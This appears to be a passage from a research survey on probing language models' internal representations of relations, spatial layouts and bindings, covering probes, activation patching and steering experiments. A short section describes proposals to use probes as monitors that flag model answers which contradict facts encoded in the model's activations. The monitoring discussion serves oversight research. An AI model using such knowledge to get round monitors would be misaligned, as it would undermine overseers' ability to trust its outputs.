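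The thematic-role graphs come from the same sampler as the layout graphs. If the model used one general-purpose plane for any graph with two relation types, the subspaces for roles and layouts should coincide. They are separate, which is evidence against such a plane, although the two probes were also trained on different names. Applying the layout probe directly to texts about people would test this further.

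### A decoder that binds instead of subtracting

Hewitt points out that a probe can only show whether a model encodes a structure in a form the probe can extract. The polar probe assumes that a relation is a step from one entity's vector to another's. If a model represented families in some other way, the probe could score poorly even though the information was present and easy to use.

*Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2026) studies OthelloGPT, a small model trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Each of the 64 squares is empty, holds a piece of the player about to move, or holds an opponent's piece. An ordinary linear probe has a separate direction for each of the 192 combinations of square and content, and decodes the board from the model's activations with 99% accuracy.

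Their probe instead treats squares as roles and contents as fillers, as in Smolensky's tensor products. It learns one vector $r_s$ for each square and one vector $f_c$ for each kind of content. A linear map $M$ turns a single activation $h$ into a table of numbers, and the score for content $c$ on square $s$ is

$$r_s^{\top}\, M(h)\, f_c.$$

This probe uses 52 numbers for each square and two for each kind of content. It also reached 99% accuracy, with 56,582 weights instead of the linear probe's 98,304. Compressing the linear probe to about the same size reduced its accuracy to 85%, so the division into squares and contents does more than remove redundancy.

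High accuracy still didn't show that this structure came from OthelloGPT. Lee and colleagues gave every combination of square and content a random vector, summed the vectors for each board, and trained the same probe on the sums. It reached 99% again. Distances between squares on the board explained 54% of the variance in the similarities between the probe's vectors for those squares when it was trained on OthelloGPT, but only 24% when it was trained on the random sums. A polar probe needs a similar comparison with artificial activations, such as the counts of shared sentences suggested earlier.

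Lee and colleagues also used both kinds of probe to change the board that the model represents, and the model's legal moves changed correctly in nearly every case. The two probes therefore work equally well for altering the model, and the experiment doesn't establish that OthelloGPT itself computes tensor products.

The main advantage of binding for relational graphs is that it doesn't require entities to occupy positions. "Mother of Ben" and "mother of Anna" can be two roles with the same filler, Amelia, so a probe of this kind could represent a whole family tree. However, the researcher has to specify the roles in advance. The roles on an Othello board never change, but a dataset with new people in every text would need roles that the probe can construct from those people's names.

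### Tests on newer models

Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-7B and the Pythia models are small open models that are at least two years old. Researchers have tried related probes on newer models, but with other kinds of text.

Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026), in *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, probed Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, and ran further tests on Llama-3, Gemma-4 and Ministral-3. The prompts contained random walks of 48 to 80 steps between the names of fruits on a hidden grid. Their probe projects the average activation for each fruit to a point $z$ and estimates the probability that fruits $u$ and $v$ are neighbours as

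$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{\|z_u - z_v\|^2 - \beta}},$$

where $\beta$ is a learned threshold. They trained it on 500 walks and used only two dimensions for ordinary grids. For a grid whose opposite edges join up, they used four, because each axis is then a circle and needs two dimensions of its own.

The probe identified neighbours clearly better than chance in all three Qwen3 models, and no better than chance on random noise. Two dimensions leave less room for blends of names than 32 do, but blends of neighbouring names would still tend to be somewhat closer together. The probe also has no prototypes, so its results are evidence that a relation exists, but not of its type.

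Matsutani and colleagues put solved examples with other grids before the walk and found that a newly trained probe decoded the grid as well as before. But a probe trained on prompts with these examples failed on prompts without them, because the model represented the grid in a different part of its activation space. This problem could affect any probe, so a drop in score after a change of prompt may mean only that the representation has moved. Training a second probe on the new prompts would show whether the activations still encode the graph.

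Chen and Chin trained structural probes on ordinary parse trees for 13 models from the Gemma-3, Llama-3, Mistral and Qwen families, with 1 to 27 billion parameters. They then applied the probes to questions such as "What did she think he ate?" and "What did she expect him to eat?". The subject and verb of the inner clause (*he* and *ate*, or *him* and *eat*) are always one link apart in the parse tree. But in all 13 models, the probes placed them closer together in the first question, and further apart in the second, than in "What did she see him eat?". The probes' distances evidently reflected something about the sentences that the training targets did not contain.

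The same idea could help to show whether a model represents a map of the objects or only which objects share sentences. Two objects that are two links apart are a distance of 2 apart on the grid if the links form a straight line, but 1.41 if they turn a corner. The probe's training target is the same in both cases. If the probe still places the corner pairs closer together, after matching for how often the text mentions each object, the difference must come from information in the activations that the stated links would not supply without their directions.

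## Testing whether the model uses the decoded structure

A probe can recover information that has no effect on the model's answers. A question's tokens draw on earlier activations only through attention. Each attention head multiplies an earlier activation by fixed matrices to produce a key, which determines how strongly later tokens draw on it, and a value, which is the information they receive. If these matrices filter something out, later tokens never receive it, although a probe can still read it. Information decoded from the names in Diego-Simón's closing list may also go unused, because the tokens of a question that follows the list can draw on the description directly.

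A correlation between probe errors and wrong answers is the weakest evidence that the model uses the decoded structure, because a confusing text can cause both. The evidence is stronger if changing the activations changes the answers, and strongest if it produces a particular wrong answer that a hypothesis predicted in advance.

### Probe errors and wrong answers

Diego-Simón and colleagues gave Llama-3-8B 500 graphs and asked one question about each, such as "Which variable is immediately greater than *y*?". They recorded the logit of the correct answer, which is the score a model gives a word before converting scores into probabilities. At each layer, they calculated the rank correlation between this logit and the probe's error. Larger type errors were associated with lower logits, but larger existence errors were not.

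The question itself may explain the asymmetry. If *x* is greater than *y* and *y* is greater than *z*, then *x* and *z* both share a sentence with *y*. The model can find both sentences by matching the letter *y*, so it doesn't need the distances between the letters' vectors. To choose between *x* and *z*, it has to know which letter is greater in each sentence. The asymmetry therefore suggests that the model's answers depend on something close to the probe's directions, but provides no evidence that they depend on its distances.

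Other explanations remain possible. If the probe reads links about equally well in every graph, its existence errors vary too little to correlate with anything. The raw logit is also an imperfect measure of success. A model that gives the correct answer *x* a logit of 12 still gets the question wrong if it gives *z* 13, while a model that gives *x* only 8 gets it right if it gives *z* 5. The gap between the logits of the correct answer and the highest-scoring wrong answer would be a safer measure.

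### Steering along the prototypes

Diego-Simón and colleagues also changed the activations directly. The polar probe's prototype $p_r$ is a direction in the small projected space, so they first mapped it back into the model's activation space:

$$v = B^{\dagger} p_r, \qquad h \leftarrow h + \alpha\, s\, v.$$

Here $B^{\dagger}$, the pseudoinverse of the projection $B$, gives the shortest change in the activation that moves the projected point along the prototype. $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change, and $s$ is 1 or −1. They applied the change to the entity that was the correct answer and measured the model's probability of naming it.

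In the middle layers of Llama-3-8B, a positive step reliably raised this probability and a negative step lowered it. The effect was weaker in early and late layers. The main example is layer 11, just before the layers where the probe scores best. The effect sizes appear only as curves.

To interpret this result, suppose the question about the five-object layout is which object is left of the plane, and the answer is the ball. On a perfect map, one positive step along "left of" moves the ball from one unit to two units left of the plane. The ball is still in the correct direction but is no longer an immediate neighbour. If the model relied on distance, a large enough positive step should make the ball a worse answer. A rise in the ball's probability fits a model that relies on direction, which agrees with the correlations.

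However, comparing positive with negative steps doesn't show that the prototype is special. For a small step, the change in the answer's probability is approximately

$$\alpha\, s\, (g \cdot v),$$

where $g$ records how sensitive the probability is to each number in the activation. Reversing $s$ reverses the sign of this expression for almost any vector $v$, including a random one. A random vector probably wouldn't help consistently across many graphs, but a vector that simply made the object more prominent would.

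Diego-Simón and colleagues describe no comparison with random directions. An even better control would use the prototype for "below" when the question is about "left of". Under the polar code, this should have little effect. An experimenter could also try to produce a specific wrong answer. Moving the clock two steps along "left of" puts it in the ball's cell, so the model should start to name the clock as the object left of the plane.

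### Binding identifiers and mixed mechanisms

Research on binding has used such predicted errors for several years. Feng and Steinhardt gave LLaMA-30B texts that paired two people with two countries, such as Alice with France and Bob with Thailand, and asked which capital each person lived in. Their hypothesis was that the model gives a name and its country the same abstract identifier, and marks it by adding one vector at the name and a different one at the country. At the country, this means that

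$$\text{activation at a country} = \text{country} + \text{identifier vector}.$$

They estimated the difference between the two countries' identifier vectors by averaging over 500 texts, then used it to swap the countries' identifiers. Accuracy on the original pairs fell from at least 99% to at most 3%. Swapping the names' identifiers instead had the same effect, but swapping both restored accuracy to at least 97%. If the swaps had merely damaged the activations, making both should have lowered accuracy more than making one. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect.

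Identifiers from one task also worked in another. In texts with three people, identifiers taken from a task about coloured shapes gave 71% accuracy on the capitals task, compared with 88% for identifiers from the capitals task itself and 33% for guessing.

Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested what happens with up to 20 facts. One of their prompts lists "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea" and asks what Tim loves. A second prompt pairs Joe with ale, Ann with pie, Pete with jam and Tim with tea, in that order, and asks about Ann. They copied the activation at the last token of the second prompt into the first. The model's answer then depends on what that activation contains:

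- *Jam*, if it contains a place in the list, because Ann's fact came second in the second prompt.
- *Ale*, if it contains Ann's name.
- *Pie*, if it contains a pointer to the answer itself.

All three occurred. A fact's place in the list almost completely determined the answers for the first and last facts, but in the middle of a 20-item list it accounted for only about 20% of answers. Many other answers came from facts near the expected place. This is consistent with Zhou's finding that redirecting answers by order of mention works less well in longer lists.

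For facts in the middle, the models relied mainly on the name when the answer came last in its fact and on the pointer when the answer came first, because a word's activation can't include words that come later. In "Tim loves tea", the activation for *tea* can include Tim, but the activation for *Tim* can't include tea.

A formula combining all three sources closely matched Gemma-2-2B's answers, scoring about 0.95 on a similarity scale from 0 to 1. Using place alone scored 0.44, and assuming all answers were equally likely scored 0.50. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found similar patterns in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters.

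These results suggest that the model may find facts differently in a long description of a graph than in a short one, so lower scores on larger graphs might not mean that it has lost the structure. The two wordings of a link also put the answer on different sides of the entity named in the question, so a test set should contain both equally often.

### A grid of entities and relations

Dai and colleagues studied texts in which each person or object has several attributes, so an identifier for the entity alone isn't enough. For two of the people in one text, the facts are:

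| | Born in | Lives in |
|---|---|---|
| Sean | Phoenix | Perm |
| Jose | Austin | Berlin |

They numbered the entities and the relations in order of introduction, which gave each city a pair of numbers. They then searched the activations at the cities' names for directions that predicted these numbers. In layer 15 of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, two to five directions were enough for a nearly perfect fit. When plotted on the first two directions, the cities formed a grid, with entities along one axis and relations along the other. Qwen3-8B gave similar results.

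To test whether the model uses this grid, they moved a city's activation across the plane towards 10,000 points. The question gave an example instead of naming the relation, as in "given like Sean to Perm, Jose to?". The logit for *Berlin* was highest when the activation was inside Berlin's cell and fell smoothly as the activation moved away.

In another test, they changed the question instead of the facts. Shifting the example city by one step along the relation axis lowered the logit of the original answer and raised that of the answer in the next cell. This is stronger evidence than a drop in accuracy, because the grid predicts which answer should replace the original.

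Perturbing the activations within the grid's subspace lowered accuracy considerably, while perturbing them within a random subspace had little or no effect. Random directions are a weak control because they barely overlap with anything the model uses. Directions that encode something else about the city, such as its country, would be a stricter control.

The relation axis could still have reflected word order. To test this, Dai and colleagues kept the facts about the first entity unchanged and shuffled or removed some of those about later entities. The grid remained, and a projection learned on the altered texts predicted the original numbers with an $R^2$ of about 0.8, where 1 is perfect. Steering still worked too. Relations with similar meanings, such as hating and disliking a job, lay close together, so the axis doesn't simply count relations.

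The grid differed between subject areas. A projection learned on one area often worked poorly on another, but the fit improved after Dai and colleagues added a translation vector to the activations, which they interpret as evidence of a common structure. However, their main analysis defines a separate translation for each cell. Moving each cell's average to the average of its counterpart almost guarantees a good fit. To show a common structure, one translation would have to work for all cells.

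This grid is a table of facts, whereas the polar probe tests for a map of the scene. In a table for the five-object layout, the plane would fill the cell for "what the ball is left of" and the shirt the cell for "what the ball is below", but the arrangement of the cells would not show that the shirt is two units from the key. Dai's texts also keep entities and attributes separate. Berlin is where Jose lives but has no relations of its own, while the plane in a layout is both the answer to one question and the subject of another. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how a model handles entities that change roles like this.

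### Splicing two prompts

*Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models* (Qin, Cohen and Reddy, 2026) tested 11 models from the Gemma-3, Llama-3.1 and Qwen3 families, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. Each text states two links among three entities, and the middle entity takes part in both. The 14 settings included family trees, comparisons of age and height, compass directions, networks of genes that activate or repress each other, and equal variables. Models with more than about ten billion parameters could generally infer the unstated third relation, even when the names were random three-letter strings.

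One prompt in their central experiment states "Alice has daughter Beth. Beth has daughter Carol." Another has the same structure, with Daisy, Eve and Fiona. Qin and colleagues ran the model on both and saved the activations. They then replaced the activations at the first *Beth*, in every layer, with those at the first *Eve*, kept the rest of the first description fixed, and asked questions about the result. Different ways of storing the links predict different answers:

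| What the activations store | Eve's mother | Eve's daughter | Alice's granddaughter |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tag on each name, such as "has mother Daisy" | Daisy | unknown | unknown |
| The words in their original order | Alice | unknown | unknown |
| Two separate links, joined by the name Beth | Alice | unknown | unknown |
| Three connected roles, with a name attached to each | Alice | Carol | Carol |

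The models' answers matched the prediction in the last row. Eve had taken over Beth's role in the whole family, even though the second sentence still named Beth. When asked who Alice's daughter was, Gemma-3-27B split its probability between Beth and Eve, as expected if both names belong to the same role. The pattern held in every setting where a model could do the original task.

Two further experiments exchanged the position signals of Alice and Beth, one by swapping their activations and the other by adding spaces before the text. Neither changed the answers much, so the roles are not simply token positions.

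They could still be the order in which the text introduces people. Beth and Eve are each the middle person in their family and also the second person mentioned. The experiments can't separate these two properties because every text states the links in the same order. Putting "Beth has daughter Carol" first would separate them, because Beth would be the first person mentioned but still the middle one in her family. The shuffled descriptions by Diego-Simón and colleagues already provide such texts.

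### Swapping roles by addition

Qin and colleagues then tested whether the name and the role simply add up, as in Feng and Steinhardt's identifiers:

$$\text{activation at a name} \approx \text{name} + \text{role}.$$

In one experiment, Daisy came first in one family and last in another. Subtracting one of her activations from the other cancels her name and leaves the difference between the two roles. Adding this difference to Alice's activation and subtracting it from Carol's, in a text that didn't mention Daisy, made the models answer as if Alice and Carol had swapped places.

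The edit worked in most settings, and the exceptions were all in ordering tasks. Qin and colleagues suspect that the tokens after a name hold copies of its role, which the edit leaves unchanged. If steering one activation has no effect in a causal test, the model may have used a copy stored elsewhere.

### Links or positions

In the polar picture, all entities lie in one space, and the difference between any two gives their relation. To build such a space while reading, a model has to combine each new link with the earlier ones. It could instead store the links separately and combine them only when a question requires it.

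Qin and colleagues distinguished these possibilities with two texts that share their second sentence, "Beth has daughter Carol". The first text begins "Alice has daughter Beth" and the second begins "Alice has mother Beth". They took the activations for "has daughter Carol" from the second text and put them into the first.

Suppose the model gives each person a position by generation, with Alice at 0 and each daughter one step higher:

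| | Alice | Beth | Carol | Carol is Alice's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First text | 0 | 1 | 2 | granddaughter |
| Second text | 0 | −1 | 0 | sister |
| Spliced text, with stored positions | 0 | 1 | 0 | sister |

If Carol's activations contain only her link to Beth, the splice changes nothing and Carol should still be Alice's granddaughter. Carol's position would also be the same in both texts if the model measured positions from Beth. But Alice's activation comes before the text states any relation, so her position can't depend on how she is related to Beth.

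Answers generally followed the links in all the tasks. The clearest exceptions were in family trees. When Gemma-3-27B received the reverse splice, which puts Carol's activations from the first text into the second, it answered some questions as if it had stored her position and another from the links. It also had trouble with the link between Beth and Carol, which both texts state. Stored positions would explain this, because Beth would be at −1 and Carol at 2, too far apart for a mother and daughter. Llama-3.1-70B showed a similar exception with the original splice.

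In Llama-3.1-70B, the activations at the second relation word reflected both relations in the text, while those at the final name mainly reflected the latest relation. Both kinds of information may therefore be available, and Qin and colleagues don't know what determines which kind the model uses.

Positions appeared most clearly in families. Although families don't fit in a flat space, the generations in these texts fit on a line because everyone is female and the only stated relations are mother and daughter. Some ordering tasks also showed hints of stored positions, but these were harder to interpret because the models often failed to answer "Unknown" when the text left a comparison open.

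Qin and colleagues also planted a false memory that worked in only one direction. They found that the names mattered in only about 200 of the keys and values, roughly 1% of the total, and replaced some of Alice's values in this set with Daisy's. Gemma-3-27B still named Beth as Alice's daughter, but it now named Daisy as Beth's mother.

In a polar code, the step from one person to another is exactly the reverse of the step back, so moving a person should change the answers in both directions. The false memory didn't do this, so it can't be a simple movement in one shared space. But the roles could still have such a space, because the edit changed the name the model retrieved for Alice's role and may have left the relation between the roles untouched. With yes-or-no questions, editing the keys did change the answers in both directions.

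### Where each study reads the model

The two studies intervene at different points. Qin and colleagues splice activations within the description, while the polar probe reads activations at the names in a list that follows it. In a shuffled description, most names appear before all the links have been stated, so the model could assemble a complete map only later, for instance at the names in the list.

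This can't be the whole explanation. Carol is at the end of her text and could have had a position relative to Alice, but the answers usually didn't reflect one. The prompts also differ. Diego-Simón's layout prompt asks for the coordinates of every object, while Qin's asks the model to answer a question about the stated relations.

The two sets of results may be compatible. The type score's answer key gives directions only for linked pairs, and shared sentences could produce much of the existence score. The polar probe might therefore score well even if the model has no map and only copies separate links from the description to the names in the list.

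*Who Is Left of Whom?* (Song, Paperno and Gatt, 2026) provides some evidence that it matters where activations are read. Song and colleagues tested three models that accept images and the text-only models they are based on. The text-only models read descriptions of two or three objects, then a question such as "Is the blue square to the left or right of the green triangle?". The researchers swapped the positions of the two objects in the question within the description, then copied activations from the original run into the altered one to see where this restored the original answer.

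Copying the objects' names in the description worked best in the early and middle layers. The names in the question became more important in the middle layers, and the final token became more important in the late layers. Changing the names in the description also shifted the location information at the names in the question, so information flows from the names in the description to those in the question.

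Song and colleagues then subtracted what was specific to each object and calculated an average vector for each location, such as left or right. Swapping these vectors at the names in the question reversed up to 47%, 65% and 46% of answers in the three text-only models. Random vectors, vectors with shuffled labels and perpendicular vectors had much weaker effects. The models therefore use a location code that different objects share, at least in the question.

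The answer also depends on which object the question asks about, since "Is the square left of the triangle?" and "Is the triangle left of the square?" have opposite answers. Song and colleagues found a separate direction for this role and strengthened it while text-only models answered questions about descriptions of photographs from a benchmark. The models answered both questions in a reversed pair correctly 3 to 9 percentage points more often, a gain that can't result from just damaging the model.

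These scenes are small, however, and the question asks about location, so the model may compute the locations only because it needs them. Diego-Simón's list asks who or what the entities are, without mentioning a relation. An experiment to settle the disagreement should therefore use the same model and the same descriptions, and test both places. Take four objects connected by three links:

```
   .     clock    key
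  ball   plane     .
```

The text states, in shuffled order, that the ball is left of the plane, the plane is below the clock and the clock is left of the key. The list of names comes next, followed by a question about where the key is relative to the ball. The experimenter then limits what the model can use to answer the question. Qin and colleagues offer a way to do this without deleting any tokens, by replacing the unwanted attention keys and values with their averages over many other texts.

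If the question can draw only on *ball* and *key* in the list, a model with a shared map can still answer that the key is above and to the right, but a model with separate links can't, because the ball's only link leads to the plane and the key's only link leads to the clock. The model with separate links should succeed again when all four names in the list are available. The experimenter would then repeat the test with the last mentions of *ball* and *key* in the description.

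If the two names are enough in the list but not in the description, the model stores links while reading and assembles a map afterwards, and both studies' conclusions hold for the places they examined. If two names are not enough in either place but all four are, the polar probe has been detecting links. If two names are enough in both places, the preference for links in Qin's experiments probably depends on the task or the prompt. The test should therefore include a version of the layout prompt that doesn't mention coordinates.

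Steering could confirm the result. If the model uses a shared space, moving *key* in the list along the prototype for "below" should change the key's relation to every other object. If the model uses separate links, the move should change only the answers that depend on the link between the key and the clock, and the model should need that link to produce those answers.

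## Choosing between synthetic and naturalistic text

A probe that recovers a layout from sentences such as "The ball is left of the plane" may fail on people's descriptions of real rooms. Researchers can test this with naturalistic text, but they give up some control.

With a generator, the researcher knows every link and every missing link, can balance which name comes first, and can always produce more texts. In *Latent Causal Probing*, Jin and Rinard (2024) argue that if a researcher has an exact causal model of how a text came about, a probe can test whether a language model has learned to represent the causal model's hidden variables. They had such a causal model for texts about navigating a grid world, and argue that it allows strong conclusions from probing. Their causal model covers the language model's training text. A researcher who generates descriptions of layouts has the same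 knowledge about the prompt, but not about Llama's vast training data, so associations with particular words still need separate controls.

Natural text contains unstated relations. Mirzaee and Kordjamshidi (2022), in *Transfer Learning with Synthetic Corpora for Spatial Role Labeling and Reasoning*, collected questions that people wrote about descriptions of real images. In one description, a grey car is in front of a grey house with plants on the balcony. According to the answer key, the plants are in the house and not in front of the car. To reach these answers, a reader has to know that the balcony is part of the house. A stricter reader might object that plants on a balcony are outside, so the key depends on judgement. Texts from a grid sampler avoid such disputes but never require this kind of knowledge.

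### Word distance and syntax probes

Researchers have usually tested probes for grammar on ordinary text in which linguists have marked the links between words. In *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025) trained the structural probe and the polar probe on such text, taken from blogs and other web pages. They then tested them on unseen web text and on 80,000 generated sentences. They did this for Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and BERT-large. For each sentence, they built the tree that connects all the words with the smallest total probe distance, and they counted a true link as found if the tree contained it.

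On web text, the probes missed more links between words that were far apart, and more links deep in the structure of a sentence. In ordinary sentences, these two properties can occur together, which makes it hard to tell which one causes the errors. The generator could vary them separately:

- In "The mouse quickly and silently moves", the adverbs separate the subject from its verb without adding another noun or clause.
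- In "The mouse that the cat that the fox protects chases moves", *fox* and *protects* stay next to each other however many clauses surround them.

Both properties mattered. A distance of three words between subject and verb was enough to lower accuracy by 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The generated sentences also revealed a failure that average scores on web text had hidden. In sentences like "The mouse by the cat moves", the polar probe tended to link the verb to both *mouse* and *cat*, and its wrong analyses outnumbered its correct ones. Diego-Simón and colleagues suggest that the training text partly explains this failure. Most of its links join adjacent words, so a probe can learn to treat adjacency as good evidence of a link. They recommend training probes on controlled sentences too. Both probes still did far better than a guess based on word distance alone.

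The closing list of names in the five-domain dataset protects the polar probe from this bias, but it does not protect a probe that reads names where they occur in a story.

Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*, returned to natural text, using the *Wall Street Journal*, and scored 42 grammatical relations separately. In all five models, which had up to 6 billion parameters, accuracy fell steeply over the first few words of distance and then levelled off. A grammatical relation links a head to a word that depends on it, and accuracy was also lower for relations with more varied heads. Each additional bit of head diversity, on a measure that treats similar words as partly the same, went with a drop of about 8 percentage points. Head diversity, together with the average and spread of the distances, accounted for 74%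 of the variance in accuracy between relations.

A generator with a small vocabulary would have hidden this effect. For example, all the relation types in a domain of the five-domain dataset use the same 13 names. But relations in a newspaper differ in many ways, so we can't tell from the analysis whether varied heads cause the difficulty. Researchers could test this with a generator that keeps the sentence pattern and word distances fixed, but draws the heads from 10 verbs in one dataset and 1,000 in another.

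### When the result changes with the text

A finding from one text collection can fail on another. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi and colleagues, 2021) describes an early example. The sentences that most strongly activated a BERT neuron often seemed to share a simple theme, but sentences from a different collection suggested a different theme for the same neuron.

Zhou measured a less drastic change with a causal test. The ordinal vectors, which redirect a model's answer from one fact to another, came from lists of who eats what, and Zhou applied them to paragraphs of 37 to 87 words. Each paragraph stated four facts, using four of sixteen sentence forms such as "For lunch, Petra had the buckwheat". None of the sixteen forms contained *eats*, and four put the food before the person. Each paragraph also had a total of two or three unrelated sentences between the facts, for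 example about the weather.

| Change to the activation | Text | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal vector from lists | lists | 80.5% | 52.2% | 29.3% |
| Ordinal vector from lists | paragraphs | 44.5% | 42.4% | 14.0% |
| The model's own activation for the other question | paragraphs | 92.8% | 96.3% | 83.1% |

The models could understand the paragraphs, answering at least 99% of the questions correctly without any intervention. Replacing the activation with the one for the other question still worked well, as the last row shows. Either the vector was specific to lists, or any vector of this kind has less effect on paragraphs. To find out which, Zhou computed new vectors from lists and from paragraphs about the same people and foods, and applied each to both kinds of text.

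| Vector from | Applied to | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lists | lists | 78.1% | 52.8% | 22.4% |
| lists | paragraphs | 44.0% | 43.4% | 10.2% |
| paragraphs | lists | 41.1% | 24.1% | 12.2% |
| paragraphs | paragraphs | 40.2% | 32.3% | 8.5% |

The paragraph vector did worse on paragraphs than the list vector in all three models, so Zhou concludes that the drop comes from the paragraphs themselves rather than from using the wrong vector. The two kinds of vector pointed in similar directions, with cosines of 0.75 to 0.81. But a fact's place in the text accounted for only 45%, 23% and 33% of the variation in activations between questions about the same paragraph, compared with 71%, 39% and 53% for lists. The models evidently use much the same code in prose as in lists, mixed with more information that depends on the particular text.

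The paragraphs differed from the lists in verbs, word order, length and unrelated sentences, so the experiment doesn't show which of these weakened the effect. The format around a text can also matter. With the facts in lists, the vector succeeded in 72.2% of cases in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct when the prompt was plain text, but in 48.0% when the prompt used the model's normal chat format.

### Tests on stories and translations

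In the five-domain study, Diego-Simón and colleagues tested whether their layout probe depended on its templates. They trained it on the usual descriptions, then applied it to layouts that a language model had described in more varied wording, and to versions in Italian, Spanish, French and English. The scores, which they published only as a graph, were far above chance and those for an untrained model.

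A probe that had only learned to recognise the English phrase "left of" would have failed this test. But a probe that relies on which entities appear in the same sentence could pass it if each sentence in the new texts still states one link, so the type score is better evidence of transfer. The test also covers only layouts, which are probably one of the easier cases, whereas in a story about a family, a writer might refer to "her brother" or "the twins" without naming anyone.

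Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) tested a different kind of probe in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*. A propositional probe turns activations into simple statements, such as "Alice lives in Laos". It identifies the names and attributes in the text, then pairs those whose activations are similar in a small "binding subspace". The researchers trained their probes on templates and found that they also worked when the same kinds of facts appeared in short stories or in Spanish translation.

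They proposed using such probes to monitor models. A monitor could flag an answer that contradicts a fact recorded in the model's activations. One of their tests used texts such as "The nurse lives in Singapore. The CEO lives in Canada." The text then states that the person in Singapore is male and the person in Canada is female. A model that relies on stereotypes may still answer that the CEO is male.

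Dai and colleagues repeated this test with their grid of entities and relations, on 400 texts and the same model, Tulu-2-13B.

| Method | Text fits the stereotype | Text contradicts it |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the model | 100% | 56% |
| Binding subspace of Feng, Russell and Steinhardt | 93% | 83% |
| Grid of Dai and colleagues | 95% | 94% |

The figures in the first two rows are approximate because Dai and colleagues estimated them from bar charts. When the text contradicted the stereotype, both ways of reading the activations were much more reliable than the model's answer. But the grid method only has to decide whether *female* belongs to the first or the second person. In the published example, the text gives the genders in the same order as the people. If all 400 texts do this, the method could succeed by detecting which sentence *female* is in. A fairer test would reverse the order in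 half the texts.

A working monitor would have to handle a harder problem than either test poses. With these methods, the researcher chooses in advance a few kinds of facts to look for, but a user's prompt can contain anything.

### Text rewritten by a model

The stories in studies like these are usually still machine-generated. For their main dataset, Dai and colleagues filled tables with facts, such as which countries manufactured, designed, imported and banned each of three products. They used templates to turn each table into plain sentences, then had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, rewrite the sentences as a story. They produced 1,000 stories for each of five subjects.

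The rewriting changed the sentences more than the organisation. In the published samples, the people and products, and the four facts about each, appear in the same order as in the table. A probe that relies on the order of the facts could do as well on these stories as on the templates. Some stories also end with a similar kind of moral, such as "Each item told a tale of international trade".

Rewriting can also change a fact. In one template, a boot "is exported to Turkey". In the rewritten story, the boot "had made its way to Turkey for export", which could mean it will be exported from Turkey. Every rewritten text therefore needs the same checks as a filled template.

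Dai and colleagues acknowledge that their stories may not capture the complexity of real writing. Text written by another model may also be unusually easy for a model to process, because it is close to what the model would have written. Testing the same probe on human-written and model-written descriptions of the same scenes would show how large this advantage is.

### Designs in between

A designer can make templates more varied without having a model write the whole text. CLUTRR paid people for paraphrases. Mirzaee and Kordjamshidi instead collected many expressions for each spatial relation and had their generator select among them. Their synthetic dataset, SpaRTUN, takes objects and positions from existing image data, and a program derives further relations from them. The average text has eight sentences and mentions ten relations. When models were trained on SpaRTUN first, their results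 improved on several other spatial datasets, including the questions about real images, especially when those datasets had few training examples. This shows that varied synthetic text can be useful for training, but not that models represent synthetic and naturalistic text in the same way.

A long list of expressions can include some that suit only certain scenes. SpaRTUN can use "north" for "above", which works on a map but not for a lamp above a table. A designer who wants to describe rooms would have to remove such expressions.

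A designer can also add unrelated sentences, like Zhou's remarks about the weather, to increase the distance between facts without changing the graph. For a more realistic graph, the designer can rename the entities in a real network, as with the metro maps.

Annotated real documents are the most natural option, but a missing annotation doesn't mean a relation is absent. Re-DocRED, for example, revises an earlier dataset of documents in which many true relations were not annotated. Missing annotations are a serious problem for the existence score, which needs the correct distance between every pair of entities. On real documents, it is safer to score only the direction and type of the relations annotators marked.

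Dai and colleagues looked for their grid in Re-DocRED. They numbered the relations in each document in the order the dataset introduced them. In a document about the US politician Bill Cole, for example, his date of birth is 1, his nationality 2, his party 3 and the West Virginia Senate 4. They trained a new projection on the training documents and used it to predict these numbers in other documents. The experiment therefore tests whether real text contains a similar code, not whether the code from the stories transfers. The predictions were best for the 50 documents most similar to the training documents.

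This result could have a simpler explanation. Biographies often begin with a date of birth, followed by nationality and occupation. A projection could learn to give dates a low number and political offices a high one, without detecting any binding between facts and people. It would do best on documents that resemble its training documents. Dai and colleagues compared their results with randomly shuffled numbers, but shuffling also removes this regularity, so the comparison can't rule out this explanation. A better control would predict the numbers from the words' initial vectors, before the model has used any context.

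### From templates to captions, one step at a time

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether Llama-3.1-8B represents left, right, above and below the same way in ordinary descriptions as in templates. The researcher can start with 50 layouts and change the text in stages, keeping the earlier changes at each stage, because going straight from templates to photo captions would change too many things at once.

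| Step | Change | Example | What a drop would suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | "The ball is left of the plane. The ball is below the shirt." | This is the starting score. |
| 2 | New phrases | "The plane has the ball to its left." | The probe or the model depends on certain phrases. |
| 3 | Unrelated sentences between facts | "It had rained that morning." | The model keeps track of the facts less well when they are spread out. |
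| 4 | Pronouns | "The plane has the ball to its left. It had rained that morning. The toy is below the shirt." | The model doesn't fully connect *the toy* with *ball*, or the probe needs both names in one sentence. |
| 5 | Rewriting by a model | A short story about a playroom | The new style or order of facts matters, or the rewriting contains errors. |
| 6 | Human writing | People describe a picture of the same layout. | People leave more unstated, or models find human prose harder. |
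| 7 | Real captions | "A grey car is in front of a grey house." | New objects, new graphs or faulty annotations may also play a part. |

Step 4 replaces one of the names with a pronoun or a general noun, which must fit only one object. *The toy* works here only if the text has made clear that the plane is not a toy. The pronoun *it* is safer when the ball is the subject of both sentences, as in "The ball is left of the plane. It is also below the shirt."

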